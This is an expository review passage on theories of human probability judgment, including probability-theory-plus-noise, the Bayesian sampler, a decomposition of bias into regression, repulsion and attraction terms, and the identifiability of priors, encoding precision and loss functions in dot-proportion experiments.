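In PT+N, people misread some of their samples before counting them, while in the Bayesian sampler they apply a prior after counting. *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to separate the theories. If a person believes an event never happens, then under PT+N they misread a few samples on some occasions and none on others, so their answers vary around d. Under the Bayesian sampler, they count zero occurrences every time, so every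 answer is exactly d.

To turn this into a test, let m be a person's average answer to one question. Under PT+N, each instance counts as the event with probability m, and the answer is the share of N such instances. The variance of a share is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{m(1-m)}{N}$$

The misreading rate does not appear separately, because it changes the variance only by changing m. Under the sampler, the answer is (1 − 2d)S/N + d. Adding d does not affect the variance, and multiplying by 1 − 2d scales it by the square of that number:

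$$\text{Var} = \frac{(1-2d)^2\,p(1-p)}{N}$$

Since m = (1 − 2d)p + d, it follows that p = (m − d)/(1 − 2d). Substituting this gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac{(m-d)(1-d-m)}{N} = \frac{m(1-m)-d(1-d)}{N}$$

The table compares the two theories for the earlier settings, N = 10 and b = 1, so that d is one twelfth.

| True probability | Average answer in both | Standard deviation, PT+N | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
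|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Both theories predict that judgments vary less near the ends of the scale, and that their variance is a linear function of m(1 − m) with a slope of 1/N. PT+N predicts an intercept of zero, whereas the sampler predicts a negative one, −d(1 − d)/N. Typing mistakes and misunderstandings add variance, so they could hide a negative intercept but would not usually create one.

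In 2020, Howe and Costello compared scatter with the true probabilities. Misreading alters that relationship but not the one between scatter and average answers, which researchers can use without knowing the true probabilities.

Many other models of judgment calculate one definite answer and then add random error, an approach that *Noise in Cognition* (2024) describes as treating noise as an afterthought. These models instead predict about the same scatter across the scale, which would give a nearly flat line with a positive intercept.

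Sundh and colleagues applied the test to both 2020 experiments and to two new ones. In one new experiment, 69 people answered questions about other kinds of weather. In the other, run in spring 2021, 111 people answered questions about single future events, such as Joe Biden winning a second term. Participants answered each question three times.

| Experiment | People | Intercept | Samples, N | Prior, b | Implied d |
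|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, closely linked weather | 59 | −0.026 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 2020, other weather | 84 | −0.007 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| New, weather | 69 | −0.024 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| New, future events | 111 | −0.006 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

All four intercepts were reliably negative, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The estimated samples were small, with about three to seven instances. Before using the method on people, Sundh and colleagues tested it on simulated data. They found a negative intercept in all 100 data sets simulated with a prior and in none of the 100 simulated without one.

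The evidence is much stronger for groups than for individuals. Only 76 of the 323 participants individually had a significantly negative intercept. Three answers per question give a poor estimate of variance, and in the simulations the method often missed the effect in individuals who had it. An experiment with many more repetitions could show whether nearly everyone adjusts their samples or only some people do.

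All the estimates of b are below 1, so the prior is U-shaped and favours extreme probabilities. This agrees with the language evidence that Frydman and Jin cited. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater had already obtained b = 0.27 from English phrases for probability. As in Frydman and Jin's model, a U-shaped prior still produces conservatism. With b = 0.29, someone who draws three samples and finds no instance of the event answers 0.08 rather than 0.

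A negative intercept counts against PT+N as a complete explanation, but it does not rule out misreading. People might misread some instances and then adjust the count, in which case the test would detect only the adjustment. Sundh and colleagues think there is little room for misreading, since earlier work on PT+N usually assumed a d of about 0.1. They also find it odd that people would misread imagined outcomes as often as recalled ones. But the identities in the Dublin experiment implied a d of about 0.235, several times the amount the prior explains in these four data sets. The rest may come from misreading or from very small samples for conjunctions.

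A log-odds code could also produce the negative intercept. If noise is constant in log-odds, the variance of the answers rises roughly with the square of m(1 − m), and a straight line fitted to that curve has a negative intercept. Sundh and colleagues acknowledge this but add that the noise must have a standard deviation above about 0.8 in log-odds to match their results. They prefer the sampler because it predicts a negative intercept whatever its settings. The test therefore separates the sampler from PT+N much better than from the theories in the earlier sections.

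Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and three other language models violated the probability identities much as people do. The models' repeated answers also varied most near the middle of the scale. This pattern of variation is by itself weak evidence that people judge from mental samples, because the models show it too, and they generate text one word at a time with no evident step of recalling and counting instances.

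### A conflicting reanalysis

The sampler also predicts that no individual answer will fall below d or above 1 − d, because the answer is d even when no sampled instance contains the event. PT+N allows answers all the way to 0 and 1.

Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, checked this using the data from the 2020 experiments. With d set to the value that best fitted each person's averages, 41% of the answers in the first experiment and 60% in the second fell outside the permitted range. Powell then fitted models to the individual answers, allowing for rounding and treating some answers as random responses unrelated to the question. Under the sampler, 43% of answers in the first experiment and 26% in the second had to be treated as random, compared with 11% and 4% under a model with misreading, which also fitted better in both experiments. Letting the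 sampler's sample size vary from answer to answer did not eliminate its disadvantage.

Powell agrees with Zhu, Sanborn and Chater about conditional probabilities. The model that fitted people's averages best let them think only of icy days when a question is about icy days. Powell concludes that people misread their samples, as in PT+N, but handle conditional questions as the Bayesian sampler does. (The formula for conjunctions that Powell prints for PT+N lacks a factor of 2. If the fitted model lacks it too, the comparison of averages was unfair to PT+N.)

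Powell thus reaches the opposite conclusion from Sundh and colleagues about the source of the bias, even though their data overlap. They disagree partly because they estimate d differently. Powell's d has to explain the whole pull toward 0.5, and for 37 people in the second experiment it was above one third. At that level, the sampler cannot produce most of the answers on the scale. The d in the variance test measures only what happens after counting, and it is under 0.1. Both results could occur if people misread many instances and then make a small adjustment, although even a small adjustment is hard to reconcile with answers of exactly 0.

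Both methods have weaknesses. Powell objects that the variance test does not require a person's underlying probabilities to be consistent with one another, and that it ignores how often people give answers the sampler cannot produce. Powell's own comparison depends on assumptions about rounding and random responses, and different assumptions might have changed the result. Some of the fitted values are also implausible. A few participants appear to draw about 20 samples and misread three in ten of them. If a prior were responsible instead, b would have to be about 15, which is far too strong to be a sensible correction for a small sample.

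### Samples that depend on one another

Both theories assume that people draw each instance independently of the last, but people asked to name animals tend to list related ones together. Independent samples would also restrict people to very few answers. With three samples and b = 0.29, the only possible answers are 0.08, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.92, but people use many more.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) replaces independent sampling with a model in which each instance that comes to mind depends on the ones before it. A run of similar memories therefore gives a person less information than the same number of independent ones, so ten related instances might be worth only three or four unrelated ones. The judgment also depends on where the run starts.

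People judge the probability of "death from natural causes" differently from that of "death from heart attack, cancer or other natural causes", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Naming common examples tends to raise the judgment, and naming rare ones tends to lower it. Neither simpler theory predicts this result, but the starting point of the run of memories could explain it. If the named examples set that starting point, common ones lead to further instances, while rare ones lead to a part of memory where instances are hard to find.

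PT+N and the simple sampler do explain a related effect. When people judge heart attack, cancer and other natural causes in separate questions, the three answers usually add up to more than the answer for natural causes as a whole. Each answer includes d, so the total includes it three times instead of once.

Dependence between samples may also explain why the order of questions matters. In polls, the share of people who call Bill Clinton honest depends on whether they have just answered the same question about Al Gore. Costello and Watts can account for this by assuming that one question primes the memories people sample for the next.

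The autocorrelated model covers choices, confidence and response times as well as probability judgments. Li, Castillo and colleagues apply it to the accuracy and speed of people's decisions in *Quantitatively fitting the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler to accuracy and response time data*. Response times could also help resolve the dispute between PT+N and the Bayesian sampler, because the comparison of individual answers depends on how many samples people draw, and drawing more should take longer.

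## One equation for the rival accounts

Limits, log-odds codes, efficient codes and small mental samples can all produce conservative judgments, so conservatism alone does not identify its cause. Tong and colleagues make several of these theories comparable by splitting the bias of their general Bayesian observer into three parts. Their theorem extends a 2024 theorem by two of them, Michael Hahn and Xue-Xin Wei, from scales with one limit or none to scales with two, such as probability.

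Write f(p) for the prior and J(p) for the Fisher information, which is encoding precision squared. When the noise σ is small, the average estimate differs from the true probability p by

$$\text{Bias}(p) = A_1\,\frac{\text{sign}(0.5-p)}{\sqrt{J(p)}} + (1-A_2)\,\frac{d}{dp}\!\left(\frac{1}{J(p)}\right) + (1-A_3)\,\frac{1}{J(p)}\,\frac{d}{dp}\log f(p) + O(\sigma^4)$$

The leading term is regression from the limits. It is positive below 0.5 and negative above, so it always pushes estimates toward 0.5. The same effect appeared earlier when an observer cut off the part of the posterior below 0.

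The middle term represents repulsion from finely coded regions. Because 1/J is larger where the code is coarser, its slope points toward coarser regions, and estimates shift in that direction. The remaining term represents attraction to values the observer considers more likely. The slope of log f points toward those values, and dividing by J weakens this attraction when the signal is precise.

### When each term fades

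The factors A₁, A₂ and A₃ depend on how far the signal for p lies from the signals for 0 and 1, measured in standard deviations of the noise. All three shrink to zero as that distance grows. Regression therefore dominates close to a limit and disappears far from both limits, where the other two terms act at full strength.

The theorem gives no formula for these factors, but they are easy to calculate in simple cases. With a flat prior and equal precision everywhere, A₁ is about 0.90 at the limit, 0.41 one standard deviation away, 0.14 at two and 0.03 at three.

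The proof handles each half of the scale separately and ignores the farther limit, whose influence is exponentially small when the noise is small. It does not cover an observer so noisy that a true 0.5 could be mistaken for 0 or 1.

The last symbol, O(σ⁴), stands for everything the three terms leave out. Halving the noise divides repulsion and attraction by four but the remainder by about sixteen. In the first worked example, with its bell-shaped prior and noise of 0.1, the attraction term gives a bias of −0.10 at p = 0.9, while the exact bias is −0.08. With noise of 0.05, the attraction term gives −0.025 and the exact bias is −0.024.

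Away from the limits, repulsion and attraction combine into a single expression:

$$\text{Bias}(p) \approx \frac{1}{J(p)}\,\frac{d}{dp}\log\frac{f(p)}{J(p)}$$

Estimates move toward values where the ratio f/J is higher, meaning values that the observer expects more often relative to how finely the code represents them.

*Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder* (Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, 2021) derives the same two interior terms from different assumptions. It assumes that the signal consists of many independent parts, such as the responses of neurons each tuned to a different value, and does not require the noise to be normal. The interior terms therefore depend less on one model of the brain than the notation suggests.

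### Equal precision everywhere

If the code is uniform, 1/J has no slope and repulsion is zero, leaving only regression at the limits and any effect of the prior. If the prior is also flat, the only distortion is the one near 0 and 1 calculated earlier.

Tong and colleagues treat this as the theory of Bedi and colleagues, who derive the distortion from the limits. Tong and colleagues also put Fennell and Baddeley's theory in this group. That seems a mistake if the listener treats a stated probability as a count of successes, because counts are more informative near 0 and 1 than in the middle and so do not form a uniform code.

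### A log-odds code with a flat prior

Because the log-odds scale has no ends, all three A factors are zero, regression vanishes, and a flat prior exerts no attraction. With J = 1/[σ²p²(1 − p)²], only repulsion is left:

$$\text{Bias}(p) \approx 2\sigma^2\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

For σ² = 0.25 and p = 0.1, the bias is 2 × 0.25 × 0.09 × 0.8 = +0.036. Calculating it without the small-noise approximation gives +0.035. The bias peaks at about +0.048 near p = 0.21, falls to +0.005 at p = 0.01, and becomes negative above 0.5. This inverse-S pattern arises even though the observer expects no probability more than any other.

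The bias has several sources, one of which is the prior. A prior that is flat over probabilities peaks at even odds on the log-odds scale, because that scale stretches the ends and spreads the same prior probability more thinly there. This peak pulls the estimate toward even odds, which accounts for half of the bias at p = 0.1, or 0.018.

The other half comes from converting log-odds back into probabilities. Around p = 0.1, a step up in log-odds adds more probability than an equal step down removes. An observer who averages over a range of candidate log-odds therefore gets a probability 0.009 higher than the middle of the range would give. The signal also varies from one display to the next, and averaging over displays adds another 0.009 for the same reason.

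### Precision that follows the prior

Under the version of efficient coding that Frydman and Jin use, precision is proportional to the prior, so J = cf² for some constant c. Repulsion is then −2f′/(cf³) and attraction is +f′/(cf³), where f′ is the slope of the prior. Repulsion is exactly twice as strong, and the sum is

$$\text{Bias}(p) \approx -\frac{f'(p)}{c\,f(p)^3}$$

Where the prior rises the bias is negative, and where it falls the bias is positive. Either way, estimates move away from the peak.

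The triangular prior used earlier, which peaks at 0.5, gives a numerical check. At p = 0.7 it has a height of 1.2 and a slope of −4. With noise of 0.05 on the signal scale, c is 400, and the formula gives a bias of +0.006, which agrees with a direct calculation. If the noise doubles, the formula gives four times the bias, +0.023, but the direct calculation gives only about +0.003. The signal for 0.7 is now less than two standard deviations from the upper limit, and regression nearly cancels the outward drift.

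Wei and Stocker derived this kind of repulsion in 2015, but it appeared to contradict a basic law of probability, as the blog post *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) explains. If estimates were on average farther from the prior mean than the truth at every point on the scale, they would vary more than the truth does, which is impossible for posterior means when the prior matches the environment. The post leaves open whether the repulsion holds only locally, whether the two arguments average in different ways, or whether its own proof contains an error.

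The local explanation resolves the conflict on a scale with two limits. With the triangular prior and noise of 0.05, the average estimate is 0.706 for a true value of 0.7 and about 0.85 for a true value of 0.9. An observer with a correct prior cannot exaggerate everywhere, so explaining the people in the ring experiment whose log-odds slopes were well above 1 over the whole range would require a wrong prior or some other mechanism.

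The direction of the bias also depends on what the code is for. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford let J be proportional to f raised to a power γ, which they derive from the observer's aim and a fixed total of precision. Their result is

$$\text{Bias}(p) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\frac{f'(p)}{f(p)\,J(p)}$$

A code that maximizes mutual information has γ = 2, the case above. Minimizing the squared error of an estimate gives γ = 2/3 and a bias toward the prior's peak. Minimizing the average difference needed to tell two values apart gives γ = 1 and no bias. If the observer chooses between two options and receives the value of the chosen one, γ is 4/3, and the bias is again away from the peak.

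Frydman and Jin originally explained the inverse-S pattern by combining a U-shaped prior with a code that maximizes information. With the same prior and a code that minimizes squared error, estimates in the interior would move toward 0 and 1, the opposite of the inverse-S pattern. Two people with the same prior could therefore have opposite biases if one estimates a probability, the other chooses between gambles, and each has a code suited to the task. Tong and colleagues tested the γ = 2 version in a dot experiment in which two proportions were common, and estimates moved toward the common values.

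### The sampler as a further case

Tong and colleagues do not discuss the Bayesian sampler, and its signal, a count of remembered instances, does not have normal noise. But the count does satisfy Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's assumption that the signal has many independent parts. The parts are the N instances, each of which either contains the event or does not. Together they have a Fisher information of N/[p(1 − p)], which is lowest in the middle of the scale.

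Repulsion is then (1 − 2p)/N. A Beta(b, b) prior adds an attraction of (b − 1)(1 − 2p)/N, for a total of b(1 − 2p)/N. The sampler's exact bias is b(1 − 2p)/(N + 2b), so the approximation is good when N is large compared with b.

Splitting the bias this way explains how people could have a U-shaped prior and still be conservative, as Sundh and colleagues' estimates of b imply. With b = 0.29, the prior pulls answers outward with a strength of 0.71, and repulsion from the finely coded ends of the scale pushes them inward with a strength of 1. The inward push is stronger whenever b is above zero.

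| Observer | J is proportional to | f/J is proportional to | Bias away from the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform code, prior f | a constant | f | σ²f′/f |
| Log-odds code, flat prior | 1/[p²(1 − p)²] | p²(1 − p)² | 2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) |
| Precision proportional to the prior | f² | 1/f | −f′/(cf³) |
| Bayesian sampler | 1/[p(1 − p)] | [p(1 − p)]ᵇ | b(1 − 2p)/N |

Probability theory plus noise remains outside the scheme, because its bias comes from misread instances rather than from any inference.

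### The bounded log-odds model as an approximation

Tong and colleagues' proof that Zhang and colleagues' bounded log-odds model nearly matches a Bayesian observer requires removing the model's cut-offs. The internal scale must also widen along with the bounds, so that it neither stretches nor squeezes the log-odds. For small κ and small noise, the model's bias is then

$$\kappa V(p)\,p(1-p)\,[\Lambda_0-\text{logit}(p)] + \frac{\sigma_{\text{BLO}}^2}{2}\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

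The Bayesian observer's bias is

$$\sigma^2p^2(1-p)^2\,\frac{d}{dp}\log f(p) + 2\sigma^2p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

The right-hand terms agree if the bounded model's noise variance is four times the Bayesian observer's. The bounded model needs more noise because it converts a noisy log-odds value directly into a probability, which produces a quarter of the Bayesian repulsion at equal variance.

The left-hand terms agree if the slope of log f is proportional to Λ₀ − logit(p). This slope is positive below the anchor and negative above it, so the matching prior has a single peak, located at the anchor. When V(p) = p(1 − p) and κ equals the Bayesian noise variance, the prior can be written out:

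$$f(p) \propto \frac{e^{\Lambda_0 p}}{p^p(1-p)^{1-p}}$$

With the anchor at even odds, this prior is only twice as high at 0.5 as at the ends, so it has little effect. For a Bayesian noise variance of 0.25, attraction contributes +0.004 at p = 0.1 and repulsion contributes +0.036, so nearly all of the bias comes from the noise and the log-odds scale. A larger κ would mean a more sharply peaked prior.

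The two models match only in their average judgments. The bounded model's answers have four times the variance, or twice the standard deviation, so repeated judgments could distinguish the models. Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to the bounded model's suboptimal decoding.

The proof of equivalence also removes the bounds, although these cut-offs affected more than half of the probabilities in the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to people. The proof explains why an anchor can have the same effect as a prior, but it does not show that the cut-offs are Bayesian.

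### The case for a finer code near 0 and 1

Tong and colleagues use the theorem to predict that an inverse-S pattern implies U-shaped encoding precision, with peaks near 0 and 1. The usual weighting functions have no distortion at 0 and 1, but regression from the limits is strongest there. Since regression is proportional to 1/√J, it could vanish at the endpoints only if precision were infinite, which they consider biologically implausible. They conclude that the limits cannot be the main cause of the pattern.

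Without the prior, only repulsion remains. Repulsion pushes small probabilities up and large ones down only if 1/J rises between a probability of 0 and the middle of the scale, then falls toward 1. Precision must therefore be highest at the ends of the scale. The paper's estimates of precision from people's answers also have this U shape.

The endpoint objection applies to every code with finite precision at the ends, including the ones Tong and colleagues favour, which makes it less decisive. An observer who sometimes mistakes 0 for a larger probability must overestimate 0 on average. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford argue that precision should be finite because the brain has a limited number of neurons and each can fire only so fast. If they are right, no Bayesian observer of this kind has a curve that passes exactly through the corners.

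Infinite precision at 0 and 1 does not always remove the distortion. The sampler's Fisher information grows without limit as p approaches 0, but its estimate for an event that never occurs is still b/(N + 2b) instead of 0. A log-odds code removes the distortion completely because it places 0 and 1 infinitely far away.

The objection is better understood as one about the size of the distortion. A U-shaped code makes the distortion at the ends small, unlike a uniform code with similar precision in the middle. For example, the smoothed log-odds code for 100 dots, with 1 added to each count and noise of 0.5, is U-shaped and has a precision of 7.8 in the middle, slightly lower than the 10 of a uniform code with noise of 0.1. With a flat prior, an observer using the log-odds code reports about 0.01 on average for a true 0, compared with 0.09 under the uniform code.

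It is harder to establish how small the real distortion is at 0 and 1. The standard weighting formulas assume no distortion at either endpoint, so their fit to choices does not show how much there is. A person told that a prize is certain has nothing to estimate, and might treat certainty as a separate category. The dot experiments that Tong and colleagues analysed used proportions from 0.01 to 0.99, so they provide no direct evidence about the endpoints.

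Judgments at 1% can still help distinguish the accounts. For a true probability of 0.01, the uniform code with noise of 0.1 gives an average report of about 0.09, while a log-odds code with σ² = 0.25 and a flat prior gives about 0.015. Tong and colleagues report that models with uniform codes fit badly near the ends. This poor fit is stronger evidence than the claim that distortion vanishes at exactly 0 and 1.

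### What a suitable prior could do instead

The prediction that the code is U-shaped also depends on ignoring the prior. In the combined expression, the pattern requires only that f/J rise to a peak somewhere in the middle and then fall. A U-shaped J with a flat prior meets this condition, but so does a uniform J with a prior that peaks in the middle.

A prior can in fact copy the interior bias of a log-odds code. Let s² be the noise variance of the log-odds observer and σ the noise of an observer with a uniform code, F(p) = p. To first order, the two have the same bias away from the limits if the uniform observer's prior is

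$$f(p) \propto \exp\!\left[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\,p^2(1-p)^2\right]$$

With s² = 0.25 and σ = 0.1, this prior is about 4.8 times as high at 0.5 as at 0 and 1, which represents an ordinary expectation that middling probabilities are common. The attraction term is again +0.036 at p = 0.1, without assuming any extra precision near 0 and 1.

With noise of 0.1, the limits make the copy inaccurate by raising the average report for a true 0 to at least 0.09. Reducing the noise to 0.02 lowers that report to 0.02 or 0.03, but attraction weakens with the square of the noise. To compensate, the prior would have to be more than 10¹⁶ times as high in the middle as at the ends. An observer with a uniform code therefore can't combine this much distortion in the middle with both a believable prior and almost no distortion at the ends.

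That trade-off still supports much of Tong and colleagues' conclusion, but it makes the conclusion plausible, whereas they present it as a strict implication. The argument depends on evidence that distortion is small near 0 and 1 and considerable further from those endpoints. If someone's judgments are also badly distorted at 1% and 99%, a uniform code with a middling prior remains a possible explanation.

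A U-shaped code does not guarantee an inverse-S pattern either. If the prior is proportional to J, the ratio f/J is constant and the interior bias is zero, which is Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's case of γ = 1. A prior that puts even more weight on the ends would reverse the pattern.

The prior also has to help explain where the curve crosses the diagonal. A symmetrical code with a flat prior puts the crossover at 0.5, but in choices between gambles it is closer to a third. An uneven code or a prior that favours small probabilities could move it. For example, with a log-odds code, a Beta(1, 2.4) prior makes f/J peak at 0.37.

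## Separating the prior from the noise

A suitable prior can produce most of the same bias as a log-odds code, so researchers can't tell from average judgments alone whether the distortion comes from how people encode probabilities or from what they expect. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether data could in principle be used to distinguish between two settings of a model's components.

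Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, describe the problem in a general form. After receiving a signal m, a Bayesian observer gives the report r that has the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{p}(m) = \arg\min_{r} \int f(p)\,\ell(m\,|\,p)\,C(r,p)\,dp$$

Here f is the prior, ℓ is the likelihood, and C is the loss from reporting r when the truth is p. The calculation depends only on the product of these three functions, so multiplying each by its own function of p leaves every report unchanged as long as the three multipliers have a constant product.

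Suppose one observer has the prior 6p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5, and minimizes squared error. Another has a flat prior but multiplies the squared error by 6p(1 − p), because errors about middling probabilities matter more to it. Both give the same answer to every signal at any noise level, so running more trials can't distinguish them. To separate them, the experimenter has to know the loss function, for example by paying people according to a fixed rule, or assume, as most models do, that the loss depends only on the size of the error.

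### Two observers with the same average judgments

Even with a known loss function, average judgments leave the prior and the noise tangled together. In the first worked example, the prior had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise one of 0.1, so the signal got a weight of 0.8. Halving both numbers gives the same weight. An observer with narrower expectations and a clearer signal therefore has exactly the same average judgments. (The example again ignores the limits at 0 and 1.)

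The spread of the answers could distinguish the two observers if people reported their estimates without slips. Repeated reports of the same probability would then have a standard deviation of 0.08 for the original observer and 0.04 for the new one. But people do make slips when they move a slider or click on a scale, which researchers call motor noise. If the new observer's slips have a standard deviation of 0.069, its reports vary as much as the original observer's.

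A harder display breaks this tie. The table shows what happens when the noise in both observers' signals doubles.

| | Original observer | New observer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prior | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Noise in the signal | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Motor noise | 0 | 0.069 |
| Average report when the truth is 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spread of reports | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Average report after the noise doubles | 0.70 | 0.70 |
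| Spread after the noise doubles | 0.100 | 0.085 |

The averages still match, but the spreads no longer do. If w is the weight on the signal, τ² the prior variance and s² the variance of the slips, the reports have variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \tau^2\,w(1-w) + s^2$$

The slope of the average judgments gives w, which is 0.8 for the easy displays and 0.5 for the hard ones. The two noise levels then provide two equations for the two unknowns, τ² and s². From the easy to the hard displays, the variance of the judgments rises by 0.0036 for the original observer and by 0.0009 for the new one. Dividing these increases by 0.09, the change in w(1 − w), gives the correct prior variances of 0.04 and 0.01.

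Acerbi and colleagues found that sensory and motor noise can also trade off in this way when people estimate time intervals, and they identified experimental designs that reduce the problem. The parts of the model were easier to recover in a speed-judgment task. The strength of the prior and the number of samples trade off similarly in the Bayesian sampler's average answers.

### What can be recovered in principle

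The observers in the table have a uniform code and a bell-shaped prior. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) proves results for priors and codes of almost any smooth shape, with a loss equal to the size of the error raised to a power q. The best report is the posterior mean when q is 2 and the posterior median when q is 1. As q approaches 0, it becomes the mode, the most probable value.

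Their method recovers the code without knowing the prior or the loss. An experimenter takes one report of p and one report of a slightly larger probability, p + h, and records how often the second is higher. If there is no motor noise, encoding precision is

$$\sqrt{J(p)} = 2\sqrt{\pi}\;\frac{d}{dh}\Pr\big[\hat{p}(p+h) > \hat{p}(p)\big]$$

with the slope taken at h = 0 and a very small error when the noise is small. With a precision of 10, for example, a display of 51% should get a higher report than one of 50% about 52.8% of the time. The prior and the loss determine which number the observer reports for each signal, but a higher signal still leads to a higher report, so they do not affect this comparison.

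If the code and the loss are known, the average bias gives the slope of the prior. In simulations with little noise, 1,000 trials were enough for Hahn and colleagues to recover the basic shape of both the code and the prior. With more noise, they could still recover the code but not the details of the prior.

If the loss is unknown, the prior can compensate for it. When the noise is small, a prior f₁ with power q₁ gives the same responses as a prior f₂ with power q₂ if

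$$f_2(p) \propto f_1(p)\,J(p)^{(q_2-q_1)/4}$$

The mode counts as −1 in this formula instead of 0. If the code is uniform, J is constant and the inferred prior is the same for every loss function. But a log-odds observer who has a flat prior and reports the posterior mean makes almost the same judgments as one who reports the mode and has a prior proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, which peaks at 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.25, their average judgments of a true probability of 0.1 are 0.135 and 0.136, respectively.

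As before, several noise levels help. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise moves these two averages to about 0.216 and 0.223. The two observers are no longer equivalent, though the gap is still under one percentage point and would take a lot of data to detect. Hahn and colleagues prove that two small, different noise levels are enough to identify the prior, the code and the loss in almost all models of this kind, even if the experimenter doesn't know how large either noise level is. Symmetric motor noise and a constant rate of random guessing don't change the result.

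In the simulations, adding noise levels often helped more than adding trials in identifying the loss. With one noise level, even 40,000 trials were not always enough to identify it. Going from one level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials.

Data from real people showed the same benefit. In an earlier experiment, participants had reproduced the tilt of striped patterns shown for 20 to 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials from a single duration, the best and worst loss functions usually differed by less than 5 points of log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the answers. With the same number of trials from two durations with very different noise, the gap could exceed 20 points. Across all 9,936 trials, the best fits came from loss functions that raise the error to a high power, such as 8, and so penalise large errors severely. Most models of probability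 judgment use a power of 2, but nobody has shown that this is right for probabilities.

### Where the guarantee fails

"Almost all" leaves out at least one popular model. Its code is logarithmic, as Weber's law suggests, and its prior is a bell curve on the same logarithmic scale. In this model, switching from the posterior mean to the median multiplies every report by a constant. Shifting the centre of the prior can do the same, and a single shift matches the switch at every noise level. Hahn and colleagues found that different losses fitted real judgments of time intervals equally well, and that simulating four noise levels did not help identify the loss. They could identify it when they simulated people who had adapted to a prior with two peaks.

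*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes a similar difficulty with a model of the same kind. People may undershoot a target because they expect small values or because they consider overshooting worse than undershooting. Estimates of these two influences are strongly correlated, so the data constrain them poorly. The theorems of Hahn and colleagues do not cover loss functions that penalize overshooting and undershooting differently.

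A log-odds code is nearly logarithmic for rare events, because the odds of a rare event almost equal its probability. An experiment that used only small probabilities could therefore also fail to distinguish a shift of the prior from a change of loss. Using the whole scale should help, because the code is nearly logarithmic in 1 − p when p is near 1, and no single shift of the prior would match the effect of a change of loss at both ends.

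The theorems also require the noise to be small, but don't specify how small. They assume that harder displays add noise without changing the shape of the code, although simulations suggest that some violations are harmless. For choices between two noisy options, the equivalent result requires three noise levels. The bias formula behind these results omits regression away from the limits, which matters near 0 and 1. Most importantly, the theorems assume that a Bayesian observer produced the data when they recover that observer's components, so they can't show that people are Bayesian. Hahn and colleagues recommend simulating the fitted model and checking that it reproduces both the biases and the spread in people's answers.

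### Making some proportions more common

Researchers can also infer the prior by changing which probabilities people encounter. If the code and the loss stay the same, any change in the bias must come from a change in the prior.

In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, Xiangjuan Ren, Muzhi Wang and Hang Zhang tested this with 64 students in Beijing. Each student judged the share of black or white dots in 693 displays, without feedback. For one group of 16, every percentage from 1 to 99 was equally common. For another, about half the displays showed between 1% and 10%, and for a third, about half showed between 90% and 99%. For the fourth, about three in ten displays fell in each of those two ranges.

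The three researchers simulated a Bayesian observer that encodes percentages as log-odds and whose prior matches how often each percentage appeared in the displays. Its estimates move toward the common values, so they should be lower overall when small percentages are common and higher when large ones are. When both extremes are common, the usual inverse-S pattern should weaken.

The students' judgments changed in the opposite direction. When small percentages were common, the median student overestimated by about 2.5 percentage points on average across the scale, and the median crossover was at 0.59. When large percentages were common, the median student underestimated by about 1.1 points, and the median crossover was at 0.39. The distortion was stronger when both extremes were common, with a median area between the bias curve and zero of 0.073, compared with 0.050 when all percentages were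 equally common. The log-odds slopes in these two conditions, 0.76 and 0.82, did not differ statistically significantly.

This result counts against an observer with a fixed code and a quickly adapting prior, but not against every Bayesian model. If precision also follows the displays closely enough, as in the version of efficient coding that maximizes information, estimates move away from common values, as the students' answers did.

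The researchers did find that, in each of the three uneven groups, answers were spread more evenly from 0 to 100% than they would have been if every group had shared one distortion curve. This fits efficient coding, but the same pattern would appear if people simply liked to use the whole response scale. Frydman and Jin's experiments with lottery prices have a similar weakness.

A model of individual trials suggests that people judged each display against a running average of earlier ones, which makes a given percentage look larger after a series of small ones. It also suggests that each answer was drawn slightly toward the previous answer, particularly when the new display was similar to the last. For the group that saw all percentages equally often, raising the previous answer from 50% to 73% would raise the current one from 50% to only about 50.8%. Combining a noisy impression with a recent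 one can be sensible Bayesian behaviour, but this pull was much too weak to reverse the contrast with the running average.

The model with both influences fitted best in every group except the one that saw both extremes, where adding a running average did not improve the fit. The average of two clusters at opposite ends of the scale lies near 50%, so it would give little information about either cluster.

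### An experiment with two peaks

Tong and colleagues asked 26 people online to judge proportions in dot displays. Two proportions, equally far from 50% and chosen separately for each person, appeared especially often. An observer with a flexible prior should give estimates that are drawn toward both of these peaks. The bounded log-odds model, which has a single anchor, does not predict this, and neither does a model of an observer whose efficient code matches the prior.

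People's estimates were drawn toward both peaks, with the median estimate too high just below each peak and too low just above it. Tong and colleagues fitted a model that assumed no set formula for the prior or the code. For most people, the fitted prior had two peaks close to those in the displays. Encoding precision was still highest near 0 and 1, as in other dot experiments. They conclude that the prior had adapted during the session while encoding precision had kept its U shape.

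The model comparison measured how badly each model predicted answers left out of the fitting, again using log-likelihood. Bootstrapping then drew 10,000 new samples of 26 from the same participants to check whether a few people were responsible for the result.

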